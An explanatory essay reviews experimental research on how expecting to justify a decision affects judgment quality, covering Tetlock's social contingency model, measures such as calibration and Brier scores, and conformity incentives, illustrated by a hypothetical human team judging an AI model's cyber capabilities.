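# How Having to Justify a Decision Affects the Quality of Expert Judgment

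## What accountability means and how the quality of judgment is measured

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to other people. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, summarises 266 experiments on how this expectation affects judgment, from articles published between 1970 and 2016. The question of how accountability affects judgment arises wherever people decide under uncertainty and answer for the decision later, which now includes companies that develop AI models.

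Suppose an AI developer has a rule against releasing any model that could give an amateur substantial help in breaking into a power company's network. A newly trained model solved most of the test tasks, failed the longest ones, and did better when the testers gave it more time. Four people must decide by Friday whether the model has crossed the threshold, and they must write down why. This is an AI safety decision, meaning a developer's judgment on whether a model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour permit further training or release. The four will write a decision record, which is an account of the judgment, its evidence and its reasons, kept for later readers. They know as they weigh the test results that managers, and perhaps an outside auditor, will read the record. Knowing this may change what they conclude, what they write, or both.

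### The ingredients of accountability

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in their research review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, define accountability as an "implicit or explicit expectation" that one may have to justify one's "beliefs, feelings, and actions to others". Psychologists generally use this definition, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). Because the definition requires only an expectation, a person can be accountable even if nobody ever asks for their reasons. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) likewise treats accountability as a state of mind, which can differ between two people under the same formal rules.

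The definition covers situations in which judges may be watched, identified with their judgments, asked for reasons, or rewarded or punished afterwards. Researchers disagree on whether rewards and punishments belong in the definition. Hall and colleagues count an expectation as accountability only if the person believes that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, instead list the presence of another person, identifiability, evaluation and reason-giving, drawing on Lerner and Tetlock. They argue that accountability works through self-image and the wish for approval, so it can change behaviour even when no sanction is expected.

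In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked undergraduates to write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn, and then to grade it themselves on an 11-point scale. One group expected to defend their grades to a reader under their own names, and their grades averaged 7.21. A second group, who had to defend their grades to the same reader in writing but anonymously, averaged 7.94. A third group, who believed that nobody could trace their grades to them and that they would not have to defend them, averaged 8.27. The named group graded itself lower than either of the others, while the anonymous group did not differ reliably from the third. The reader had no power over any of the students, so accountability can affect judgment without sanctions. The lower grades seem to result mostly from being identifiable, and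 the experiment detected little additional effect from having to give reasons.

The separation was imperfect, though, because 21 of 49 students in the anonymous group thought they would not have to justify anything, and 16 of 44 in the unaccountable group thought they would. In a further experiment, the researchers traced the effect of identifiability to the students' expectation of being evaluated, which turned their attention to their weaknesses. The researchers compared accountable students' grades with those of unaccountable students, not with an independent marker's, so the lower grades may have been more accurate or merely more modest.

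Expecting to justify a view also affects judgment differently from expecting only to communicate it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, cite earlier work in which people who expected to pass their views on to someone who knew nothing of the matter became more prone to explain another person's behavior by character and overlook the pressures on that person. People who expected to justify their views became less prone to do this. Earlier research also found that raising a task's importance increased overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it. Being observed can have its own effect too. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which the presence of a video camera hurt people's learning of categories that require blending several features into one impression, but not of categories that follow a simple rule.

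Most experiments change several aspects of accountability at once. In the 1989 study by Tetlock and colleagues, the accountable students expected to explain their political opinions to another student, expected to be tape-recorded, and signed their names. The control group wrote anonymously. Such a comparison can show the combined effect of these conditions, but hardly the effect of giving reasons alone. The AI team also faces several pressures at once, and they are probably stronger because careers may depend on the decision.

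### Who asks, when, and about what

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. These elements can be combined in a vast number of ways, most of which do not seem to improve judgment. Tetlock said in a 2017 interview in Government Executive that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias. Three variables account for much of the difference between the forms that help and those that don't.

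One way accountability varies is whether the judge knows what the audience wants to hear. If the head of product has told everyone that the launch must go ahead, the AI team writes for a known audience. An outside reviewer who has given no hint of a preference is an unknown audience. Tetlock's theory predicts that people drift toward the answer a known audience prefers (conformity). When the audience is unknown, it predicts that they look for objections to their own view before others can raise them (preemptive self-criticism). Tetlock adds the condition that people must respect the audience.

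The timing of accountability also matters. Pre-decision accountability means learning of the demand for justification before seeing the evidence or making up one's mind. Post-decision accountability means learning of the demand, or meeting it, only after committing to a judgment. People then tend to spend their thought on defending the position they have taken, which is called defensive bolstering. Accountability can be post-decision even when people know about the demand from the start. In the 1989 experiment, every accountable student knew from the start that a conversation would follow, but some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and others did so afterward. The AI team's accountability will be post-decision if it announces "below the threshold" at a meeting on Tuesday and writes the record on Friday, even though all four members knew about the record the whole time.

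The last variable is what the audience judges. Under process accountability, it judges how people reached the decision, regardless of the result. A reviewer would ask whether the AI team ran suitable tests and considered other interpretations of what they showed. Under outcome accountability, the audience judges how the decision turned out, regardless of the method, so a reviewer would wait to see whether anyone used the model to attack a network. Hybrid accountability combines the two. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a trader who can earn a lot by being right within the firm's risk limits but can lose the job for making "too much money" outside them.

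### Measures of good judgment

Claims that accountability improves judgment need a measure of good judgment, and researchers use several, which do not always move together.

The simplest measure of judgment quality is error against a known answer. Hoffmann and colleagues showed people drawings of bugs and had them estimate each bug's toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 50, from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. A formula determined the right answer, so the researchers could calculate the error in every estimate. They summarised the errors as a root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1 and 7 give √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, more than their plain average of 4, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. In the first experiment, participants' errors fell from roughly 10 points at the start of training to roughly 5 at the end.

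Consistency is how closely a judge's repeated judgments of the same case agree. The participants in that study judged 15 new bugs four times each, and the researchers correlated their judgments across rounds. Someone who rates every bug 10 points too high every time is perfectly consistent but inaccurate. Giving different answers to the same question guarantees some error, because at most one of them can be right.

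Many expert judgments take the form of a probability, and these can also be measured by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the rate of being right, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a forecaster who gives every model a 20% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to release. A better forecaster gives 20 models a 90% chance, of which 18 prove dangerous, and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, of which two do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and also separates most of the dangerous models from the harmless ones.

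The Brier score captures both qualities in a single number. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. For a question with two possible answers, one takes the gap between the forecast and the truth for each answer, squares both gaps and adds them. Someone who gives 75% to an event, and therefore 25% to its not happening, scores as follows if the event happens:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125

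If the event does not happen, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. The scale runs from 0 to 2, though some researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure. In the example of the 100 models, the forecaster who always says "20%" averages 0.32, and the one who separates the cases averages 0.075.

Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 75% chance but claims 95% worsens their expected average score from 0.375 to about 0.455. This holds over many forecasts, but luck can outweigh skill on a single question. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an organisation that looks only at accuracy may reward analysts who handle evidence carelessly but happen to have been right about a few big recent questions.

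They also separate discrimination, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the choice of how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. In their example, three analysts must say which countries are nuclear proliferators. All three discriminate equally well, but one accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, while the others demand more evidence. Pressure from superiors can change how much evidence an analyst demands without improving how well the analyst reads it. Similarly, an AI team that fears blame for a missed danger may start to call more models dangerous. It will then catch more of the dangerous ones and hold back more of the harmless ones. The team has not become any better at telling the models apart, though this may still be the right policy given the harm each kind of mistake does.

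All of these scores except consistency require a known answer, and AI safety decisions often lack one. If the team says "over the threshold" and the company withholds the model, nobody learns what a release would have done. Tetlock and Mellers list this difficulty among the standard objections to scoring intelligence analysts, along with the problem that a warning can prompt action that makes it look false. Advocates of scoring reply that rough measures with known limits are far better than none. The AI team could, for instance, estimate probabilities for narrower questions that will get an answer, such as whether outside testers will get the model to complete one of the longest tasks within a month.

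### Complexity and accuracy

Where no right answer exists, as with political opinions, researchers have often measured the reasoning instead. Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of a question a text recognises and how far it connects them. Tetlock and colleagues give sample answers on capital punishment from their 1989 experiment. One student, whose answer scored 1, called it barbaric whatever the crime and could not see why some people had such trouble understanding this. Another was torn, believing that some crimes are terrible enough for the death penalty but that courts can also execute the innocent. This answer scored 3 because it stated both considerations without connecting them. A third student, whose answer scored 5, weighed the viewpoint of victims against that of criminals, accepted that leniency is sometimes right, and supported execution only for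 especially vicious crimes where no doubt remained about guilt.

No answer in the study scored a 7, and the group averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.05, so "more complex thinking" in this experiment means movement near the bottom of the scale. The scoring was fairly reliable, with two coders' ratings correlating at 0.87. Coders rate the structure of a text regardless of which side it takes, but the prevailing opinion can still affect the scores. The students were mostly liberal, and their conservative thoughts were associated with higher scores, apparently because those thoughts often qualified an otherwise liberal argument.

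The coders do not assess whether the conclusion is true. "The model failed the longest tasks, so it is below the threshold" would score 1. A paragraph would score higher if it weighed those failures against the gains from extra time and explained that the failures are reassuring only if an attacker could not supply that time. The lower-scoring text may still be the one that is right about the model.

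Experiments confirm that more thorough reasoning doesn't always make judgments more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who expected to justify their predictions were more prone than others to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens a prediction. Taking more into account made them worse at this task. In Hoffmann and colleagues' bug experiments, having to explain a judgment lowered people's confidence in it but didn't change their accuracy. A judgment with a persuasive rationale can also be wrong. A reader of the AI team's record can see how many considerations it covers and how well they fit together, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it can break into the network.

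## Expecting questions from an audience whose views are unknown

By the early 1980s, experiments on accountability seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. Decision-makers with insecure jobs who answered to a sceptical board were especially likely to put more resources into a failing policy. But in other experiments, people who expected to justify their views became more careful with evidence and less prone to bias. Tetlock proposed the social contingency model to explain when people react each way.

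### The social contingency model

In *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*, Tetlock (1985) assumes that people everywhere have to account for their conduct and that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He adds that people prefer whatever solution takes the least effort, so how they respond to a demand for reasons depends on which easy solutions are open to them.

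Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and has not yet taken a position, can adopt the audience's view. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It wins approval and saves the work of weighing the arguments.

People can't use this shortcut when they don't know the audience's views, because no answer is certain to please. A reviewer might ask the AI team why it set aside the model's gains from extra time, or why it is holding back a model that failed the longest tasks. To prepare for both questions, the team has to raise the objections itself and check whether its view still holds, which is called preemptive self-criticism. In Tetlock's account, people do this because they want approval and have no easier way to get it, so they don't need to care especially about the truth.

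People who have already announced a view turn to defensive bolstering instead, because they do not want to seem unwilling to stand by what they said. They may think a lot, but only to justify that view.

Tetlock's account allows for people using more than one of these strategies at a time. Someone facing an unknown audience may guess at its view and drift towards it while also looking for objections, and someone facing a known audience may consider its arguments seriously and come to agree with them. Tetlock singled out the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" as an organisational practice worth studying. In it, advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured debate. George thought it crucial that the top leaders keep their own views to themselves, advice that also follows from the model.

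In one of his 1983 experiments, Tetlock had already found part of this pattern. People who had to justify their views to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions toward that person's but didn't think in more complex ways. People who had to justify their views to someone whose views were unknown kept their positions but thought in more complex ways.

### The 1989 experiment

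Tetlock and colleagues tested all three reactions in their 1989 experiment on political opinions. They randomly assigned 325 students to eight groups of about 40. Students in two groups were unaccountable. The researchers promised them that their answers would go to another institution and could not be traced. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another student. Some knew nothing about this listener. Some learned that the listener was consistently liberal, favouring affirmative action and a nuclear weapons freeze and opposing capital punishment and University of California tuition fees. The rest learned that the listener took the opposite position on all four issues.

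Every student wrote down their thoughts on the four issues and rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). Half wrote their thoughts first, and half gave their ratings first. The ratings worked as a commitment because the listener would see them.

Besides integrative complexity, the researchers measured how one-sided the thoughts were. They took the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, and divided it by the total. Three liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would give 0.75. The eight groups averaged as follows:

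| Order of tasks | Listener | Integrative complexity (1 to 7) | One-sidedness (0 to 1) | Attitude (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.49 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| Ratings first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 4.64 |
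| Ratings first | Unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| Ratings first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| Ratings first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 4.67 |

Students showed the most complex thinking when they faced a listener whose views they didn't know and had not yet committed themselves to a position. They averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for unaccountable students who also wrote their thoughts first (F(1, 80) = 15.51, p < 0.001). An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so a larger one is stronger evidence of a real difference. The students who didn't know their listener's views also scored higher than those with a liberal listener (F = 10.48) or a conservative one (F = 5.21). The effect was reliable on three of the four issues and in the same direction on the fourth, tuition fees.

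Tetlock and colleagues had considered that people might cope with an unknown listener in a lazier way, by moving to the middle of the scale, where nobody can disagree with them very much. The students hardly did this. Their average attitude was 4.68, close to the unaccountable students' 4.80 and above the scale's midpoint of 4.

Students also conformed, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before rating their attitudes. Their attitudes averaged 5.49 with a liberal listener and 4.37 with a conservative one, and both differed reliably from the 4.80 average among unaccountable students (F = 11.93 and F = 7.53). The researchers had expected the same shift in students who gave their ratings first, because a true shortcut should need no preparation, but the listener made no reliable difference to those students' ratings (F(3, 159) = 1.38). When the researchers controlled for the number of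 liberal and conservative thoughts each student wrote, the shift toward the listener shrank but did not disappear. The students seem to have imagined the coming conversation, thought of more points that the listener would make, and partly persuaded themselves. This kind of conformity takes more effort than the model implied, and it may be more sincere.

Accountability had the opposite effect on students who had already given their ratings, making their thinking simpler. Their complexity scores averaged 1.64 when they were unaccountable, 1.39 with an unknown listener (F = 11.43), and 1.32 with a liberal listener (F = 12.94). The result for a conservative listener, 1.47, is weaker. The researchers report p = 0.05, but an F of 2.70 with these group sizes gives about 0.10 on the usual two-sided test.

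Students' thinking became simpler only when they had committed to a position and also had somebody to answer to. Unaccountable students scored about the same whether they gave their ratings first or last (1.64 and 1.56). This contradicted part of the theory of Tetlock, who had expected people to defend a position even in private, out of a wish to be consistent. Among students who had to answer to a listener whose views they didn't know, those who gave their ratings last averaged 2.05 and those who gave them first averaged 1.39, apparently because the latter had already put their position on paper.

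The one-sidedness results mostly match the complexity scores, with one exception. Uncommitted students who expected a conservative listener wrote thoughts about as mixed as those of students with an unknown listener (0.74 and 0.75), even though they knew the conservative listener's views. The students wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so imagining a conservative probably led them to include points they would otherwise have left out. People who know their audience disagrees with them may therefore think somewhat more broadly, even as they shift their conclusions toward its views.

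The students appear to have taken the coming conversation seriously. Accountable students rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, against 3.11 for the others, although they also reported having more fun. The evidence that a wish for approval drove their thinking is weaker. If it did, socially anxious students should have reacted most strongly. The researchers report that anxious students thought in more complex ways when they were uncommitted and faced an unknown listener, but the correlation they give is negative (−0.38), which would ordinarily mean that anxious students thought in less complex ways. Social anxiety did not predict conformity.

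### Fewer errors when people know in advance

None of the four political issues had a correct answer, so the 1989 experiment could not show that accountable students judged better. In three earlier experiments, Tetlock used tasks where researchers can recognise a mistake.

One of these studies, published in 1983, examined the order of evidence in a murder trial. People often give too much weight to what they learn first, which is called a primacy effect. The order in which jurors read the evidence has no bearing on guilt, so it should not change their verdict. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments showed less of this effect. According to Tetlock and colleagues, these participants attended to all of the evidence and were more willing to revise their first impressions when later evidence contradicted them. Participants who learned only after seeing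 the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments did not benefit, according to Tetlock's 1985 chapter.

A 1985 experiment examined over-attribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character or beliefs alone. In the standard task, participants hear about someone who wrote an essay defending a position an experimenter had assigned, then estimate what the writer really believes. They usually conclude that the writer agrees with the essay to some degree, even though an assigned essay is poor evidence of belief. In the 1985 experiment, accountable participants made more allowance for the pressure on the writer.

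*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports the experiment closest to professional judgment. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire and predicted the same people's answers to 16 more, so each prediction could be checked against a real answer. One group answered anonymously. A second group learned before seeing the questionnaires that they would have to justify their responses, and a third group learned this only afterward. Those who knew in advance formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately, and had more appropriate confidence in their predictions than either of the other groups.

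These studies give some support to the idea that preemptive self-criticism reduces error as well as adding complexity. But all three come from the psychologist who proposed the theory, so independent tests are important.

### Better thinking or more careful wording

Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountability can affect what analysts say they think or how they actually think. A sceptic could argue that most of the evidence concerns what analysts say they think. Someone who expects questions may mention opposing arguments and choose moderate answers without understanding the case any better. Integrative complexity scores are especially open to this doubt because coders base them on what people write.

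The timing of the demand is the best evidence that accountability does more than make people cautious. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, both accountable groups knew before making their predictions that they would have to justify them. If accountability only made people choose their answers more carefully, the two groups should have improved equally. Only the participants who knew before seeing the evidence did better, which suggests that the demand changed how they took it in. The murder-trial experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000) reports that the accountable participants in that experiment also recalled more of the evidence, which cautious wording cannot explain.

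According to the published procedure of the 1989 experiment, accountable and unaccountable students received the same promise that their written thoughts would be confidential. Only the accountable students' ratings were to go to the listener. This gave them less reason to write for show, though they may still have used the exercise to draft what they would say. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as "a process of internalized dialogue". On this view, rehearsing an answer to an imagined critic is one way of thinking a problem through, so preparing is hard to distinguish from thinking.

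A study from another laboratory complicates the evidence on over-attribution. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, proposed that accountability makes people ask whether they are entitled to judge at all. They told 80 Belgian students about a person who had been required to write an essay against either euthanasia or the closing of British coal mines. The students did not see the essay and knew nothing else about the writer. They estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour), and the researchers told them they could circle the midpoint if they felt unable to answer.

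Unaccountable students still judged the writer to be fairly strongly opposed, with an average rating of 4.55. Students who expected to defend their answers to a research director gave an average of 5.6, closer to the scale's midpoint, 7. The bias was strongest when the researchers had presented the study in terms that suited the topic, such as personality psychology for euthanasia. With that framing, unaccountable students averaged 3.3 for the euthanasia essay and accountable students averaged 6.0.

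Declining to judge without evidence is sensible, and here it reduced error, but it is not the same as reading the evidence well. In later experiments, Corneille and colleagues gave students the essay to read, and accountability alone no longer removed the bias. The bias disappeared only if the researchers had also presented the study in terms that did not suit the topic. Having read an essay, students apparently felt that they had grounds for a judgment and could defend it if asked. Similarly, expecting questions may stop the AI team from drawing conclusions where it has no test results, but do less to correct a mistaken reading of a long and impressive set of results.

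### When improvement should be expected

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock asked when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it has no effect on them and when it makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) criticised two seemingly straightforward answers to this question and proposed a framework of several factors instead. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock summarised the conditions under which accountability helps. People must expect to answer to an audience they respect, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

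Each condition follows from the model. For instance, people who do not respect the audience have little reason to work for its approval. A demand for justification that does not meet all of these conditions may still change behaviour, but the model gives no reason to expect more self-criticism.

Practical advice does not always meet all of these conditions. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) list accountability among the ways to change people's motivation and, like Tetlock, attribute its effect to heightened self-criticism. They suggest warning leasing officers that they will have to justify their evaluation of each housing applicant to other leasing officers. The warning would come in time, but colleagues in the same office often know each other's opinions of applicants. When they do, the model predicts that officers will evaluate applicants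 as their colleagues would.

Accountability does not always improve accuracy, even under apparently favourable conditions. Ruscio asked 112 undergraduates to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, on a scale from 0 to 19, from their scores on a clinical personality questionnaire. Half of the students knew before they began that they would have to justify their strategy to other participants in a recorded discussion. For each man, the students also gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. Students were overconfident throughout, in that their ranges missed the true score too often. Accountability improved the ranges in some versions of the task, but it was unrelated to the accuracy of the predictions.

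This seems to conflict with Tetlock and Kim's result, since both experiments involved predictions about personality. One difference is that Ruscio told the students which scores were relatively good predictors and which were poor ones. Accountable students therefore had less to discover by thinking harder, and their remaining task was mostly to weigh numbers consistently. Ruscio had expected little or no gain. He argued that accountability leads people to consider more information without making them better at discarding what is useless, and he explained the dilution effect the same way.

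Accountability seems to affect confidence more consistently than accuracy. Tetlock and Kim found improvement in both, Ruscio found it only in confidence and only in some conditions, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that participants became less confident but no more accurate. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, as they usually are in these tasks. If an AI team rightly lowers its certainty that a model is below the threshold from 95% to 75%, it gives its managers better information, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

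*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang and colleagues, 2017) notes another limit: nearly all of the earlier experiments took place in a single laboratory session, with little or no chance for participants to learn and adjust. The experimenters also knew the correct answers. Preemptive self-criticism might fade once people have faced the same reviewer many times and learned from feedback what the reviewer likes.

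### A recent failure to reduce bias

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge. People tend to judge wrongdoers more kindly when they themselves profit from the wrongdoing. Lu and colleagues expected accountability to weaken this self-interest bias, and they registered their predictions and methods in advance.

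In one of their experiments, 967 Americans recruited online transcribed tongue twisters for a bonus of £1. The researchers told each participant that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another participant. A fictitious "decider" then divided the penalties. For some participants, the decider fairly took £0.75 from them and £0.25 from the other person, and for the rest, the decider unfairly did the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who had profited from the unfair decision rated the decider's morality 4.33 on average, and those who had lost by the fair one rated it 4.13. Half of the participants knew they would have to explain their impressions and did so in writing, but this did not reliably change the bias.

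Lu and colleagues then tested a stronger demand. They had 644 people read short stories about misconduct, such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes, and told half of them to expect a recorded interview about the reasons for their judgments. Readers with something to gain from the misconduct rated the wrongdoer at 3.10 and other readers at 2.73, and expecting an interview did not reliably change this gap. In a further experiment with 641 people, some expected to justify how they had reached their judgments (process accountability) and others to justify how accurate or effective the judgments were (outcome accountability), but neither demand reduced the bias. The bias also persisted when the researchers asked 628 people for reasons and told half of them to base these on norms of justice, although that experiment had no comparison group that was not asked for reasons.

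These experiments meet most of the favourable conditions. Participants knew of the demand before they judged, they had no earlier position to defend, and nobody had told them what the interviewer thought. But the evidence against accountability is weaker than the large samples suggest. In the experiment with 644 people, participants who had heard nothing about an interview still rated their expectation of explaining themselves at 4.61 out of 7, above the "not sure" point of 4. Those who had heard about it averaged 5.50, so the experiment compared stronger with weaker accountability. The estimate of how accountability changed the bias was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.84 points. The whole bias was only 0.37 points, so the data are compatible with accountability having removed it.

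Lu and colleagues suspect that online anonymity weakened the demand for justification. Participants who expect to be paid regardless of what they write may not care much what an unseen experimenter thinks of their reasons, and in Tetlock's terms they would have little reason to seek approval. Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which expecting an interview did eliminate a similar bias, the tendency to judge people as more moral when they share one's attitudes.

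Lu and colleagues also suggest that people are usually unaware that self-interest is affecting them, so they can give sincere and plausible reasons for a biased judgment. This suggests that preemptive self-criticism can correct only the errors that people can imagine a critic raising. Anyone judging a murder trial can foresee being asked about the later evidence, but few people would expect an interviewer to ask whether they thought the decider was honest because he had saved them 50 pence. In another of the team's experiments, the bias disappeared when participants had it explained to them before they gave their ratings. But the same explanation failed to reduce the bias in the experiment with 641 people, even among those who also expected to justify themselves.

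## Conforming to an audience whose preferences are known

People who know what their audience wants to hear can please it by agreeing, as uncommitted students did with both liberal and conservative listeners in the 1989 experiment. Agreeing may change only what people say, or also what they believe.

In Beck's 2017 interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock calls this movement "strategic attitude shifting". He adds that the term can make it sound more conscious than it is, because some people drift toward the prevailing view without noticing. He also describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone, so they seem to have changed only what they said.

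Other shifts probably last, because people who think of reasons to agree may find some of them convincing, as the students in the 1989 experiment apparently did. Cancelling the conversation and then asking people for their opinion again would help separate the two kinds of shift, because only sincere changes should remain.

The difference matters to anyone who checks a decision record. Suppose the AI team writes "below the threshold" because the head of product wants to launch. If the members privately doubt that conclusion, an auditor who interviews them in confidence may find out. But if they have convinced themselves it is true, they will repeat it, and the auditor may mistake this for confirmation.

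Moving toward the audience's view can be reasonable. The head of product may know of a safeguard that the testers have not seen, and the team should then take that opinion seriously. But if the team took its opinion from the head of product, a reader who sees that they agree will probably count two opinions when there is only one.

### Audiences that want different things

An audience's preferences can also affect which evidence people trust. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied this in a simulated meeting where professionals from several advertising agencies assessed ads. They first judged 12 ads privately, then received research data and predicted, as a number, how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable participants expected to be for their predictions, and estimated how much weight each person gave to the research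 and to their own first judgment.

Account managers and researchers gave the research more weight when they were accountable, while creative staff gave it less. Brown attributes this difference to their supervisors, who tend to favour numbers and analysis in account and research departments, and empathy and personal judgment in creative departments. To conform, participants only needed to know what kind of reasoning a supervisor would respect, not what score the supervisor would give an ad.

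Accountability also made these professionals attend closely to the research, and when it was uninformative they relied more on their own judgment, which seems sensible. But they became more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. In Hoffmann and colleagues' bug experiments, accountability lowered confidence instead. The results may differ because the advertising staff had a method their profession approved of and could expect it to protect them from criticism, while people judging imaginary bugs had no such method.

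The result suggests that accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. If one member of the AI team answers to a statistician and another to a former hacker, the first may give more weight to the model's success rate and the second to how skilful its failed attempts looked. Each could write a defensible paragraph in the record, but having to give reasons would have made their judgments differ more.

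A person can also face audiences that disagree. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) had people read arguments about free trade that were either strong on both sides or strong on one side and weak on the other. Participants expected their views to stay anonymous, or expected to justify them either to supporters of free trade or to both supporters and opponents. Those who had read strong arguments on both sides and expected to answer to both audiences showed the most complex thinking. They could not please everyone by agreeing, so they tried to work out a compromise.

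However, participants also tried to avoid answering by passing the decision to others, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were willing to spend more time and energy on this when the audiences conflicted. Conflicting audiences may therefore produce careful reasoning mainly when people have no way out. An AI team caught between a product manager and a safety reviewer could ask for another month of tests. The tests may be worth running, but asking for them also postpones the argument. Tetlock warns in the interview with Beck that too many competing audiences can cause "analysis paralysis".

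### Protecting a reputation for competence

Tetlock explains conformity mainly by the wish for approval. Economists have shown that experts who care about looking competent can also conform when the audience has no preferred answer and wants the truth, as long as it thinks one answer is more likely than another.

Suppose that 20% of systems have a dangerous fault and that an expert inspects each one. A competent expert's test is right 90% of the time, and an incompetent expert's test is right 50% of the time. The reader of the expert's report thinks the expert is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and assumes that both kinds report what they find.

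A competent expert finds a fault in 26% of inspections, made up of real faults (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) and false alarms (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). An incompetent expert finds one in 50%. Most reports of faults therefore come from incompetent experts, and the reader should update as follows:

Probability of competence after "fault": 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

Probability of competence after "no fault": 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%

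If nobody ever learns the truth, an expert who finds a fault looks better by hiding it. This is true even for a competent expert, whose "fault" results are right 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26).

The incentive changes if the reader later learns whether the fault was there. The reader can then judge the expert by whether the report was right:

| Report | Truth never learned | Fault turns out to be present | Fault turns out to be absent |
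|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 34% | 64% | 17% |
| "No fault" | 60% | 17% | 64% |

A competent expert who has found a fault and reports it has a 69% chance of ending up at 64% and a 31% chance of ending up at 17%, for an average of about 50%. Hiding the fault swaps these probabilities and lowers the average to about 31%, so the expert does better by reporting it.

Reporting the fault helps only experts who know that they are competent, though. An expert who doesn't know whether they are competent should think that a "fault" result is right only 37% of the time. With the same table, this expert expects 34% from reporting the fault and 47% from hiding it. A 37% chance of a dangerous fault is worth knowing about, but an expert who must answer yes or no and wants to be right will say no.

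In AI safety decisions, people may learn whether a model has a fault only if the company releases it. A competent expert who reports the fault, and so prevents the release, then ends up at 34%, while one who hides it expects 31%. Reporting is still better for the expert, but its advantage shrinks from 19 points to 3.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) analyses what happens when an employer sees an expert's decision, its consequence or both. In his main model, experts do not know how able they are. His numerical example can be recast as a fund manager betting on whether a market will rise or fall, with both equally likely. An incompetent manager guesses, while a competent one recognises every coming rise but can only guess when the market is about to fall.

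If investors see both the bet and the market, a manager whose information points to a fall does better to bet on a rise anyway. If the market rises, investors will put the probability that the manager is competent at two-thirds after a bet on a rise and at zero after a bet on a fall. If the market falls, they will put it at one-half after either bet. Managers therefore always bet on a rise and are right half the time. If investors see only whether the fund made money, managers do best by following their information, and they are right five-eighths of the time. Investors also learn something about which managers are competent, which they cannot do when every manager makes the same bet.

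Prat favours secrecy only in some cases. When neither answer makes an expert look much cleverer than the other, seeing the decision does no harm and helps the employer judge ability. Seeing consequences also discourages conformity, because an expert who ignores good information is more likely to fail. The more often employers can see consequences, the more they can see of decisions without doing harm. As possible support, Prat cites research in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors question pension managers closely about their strategies. This is only suggestive, because the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

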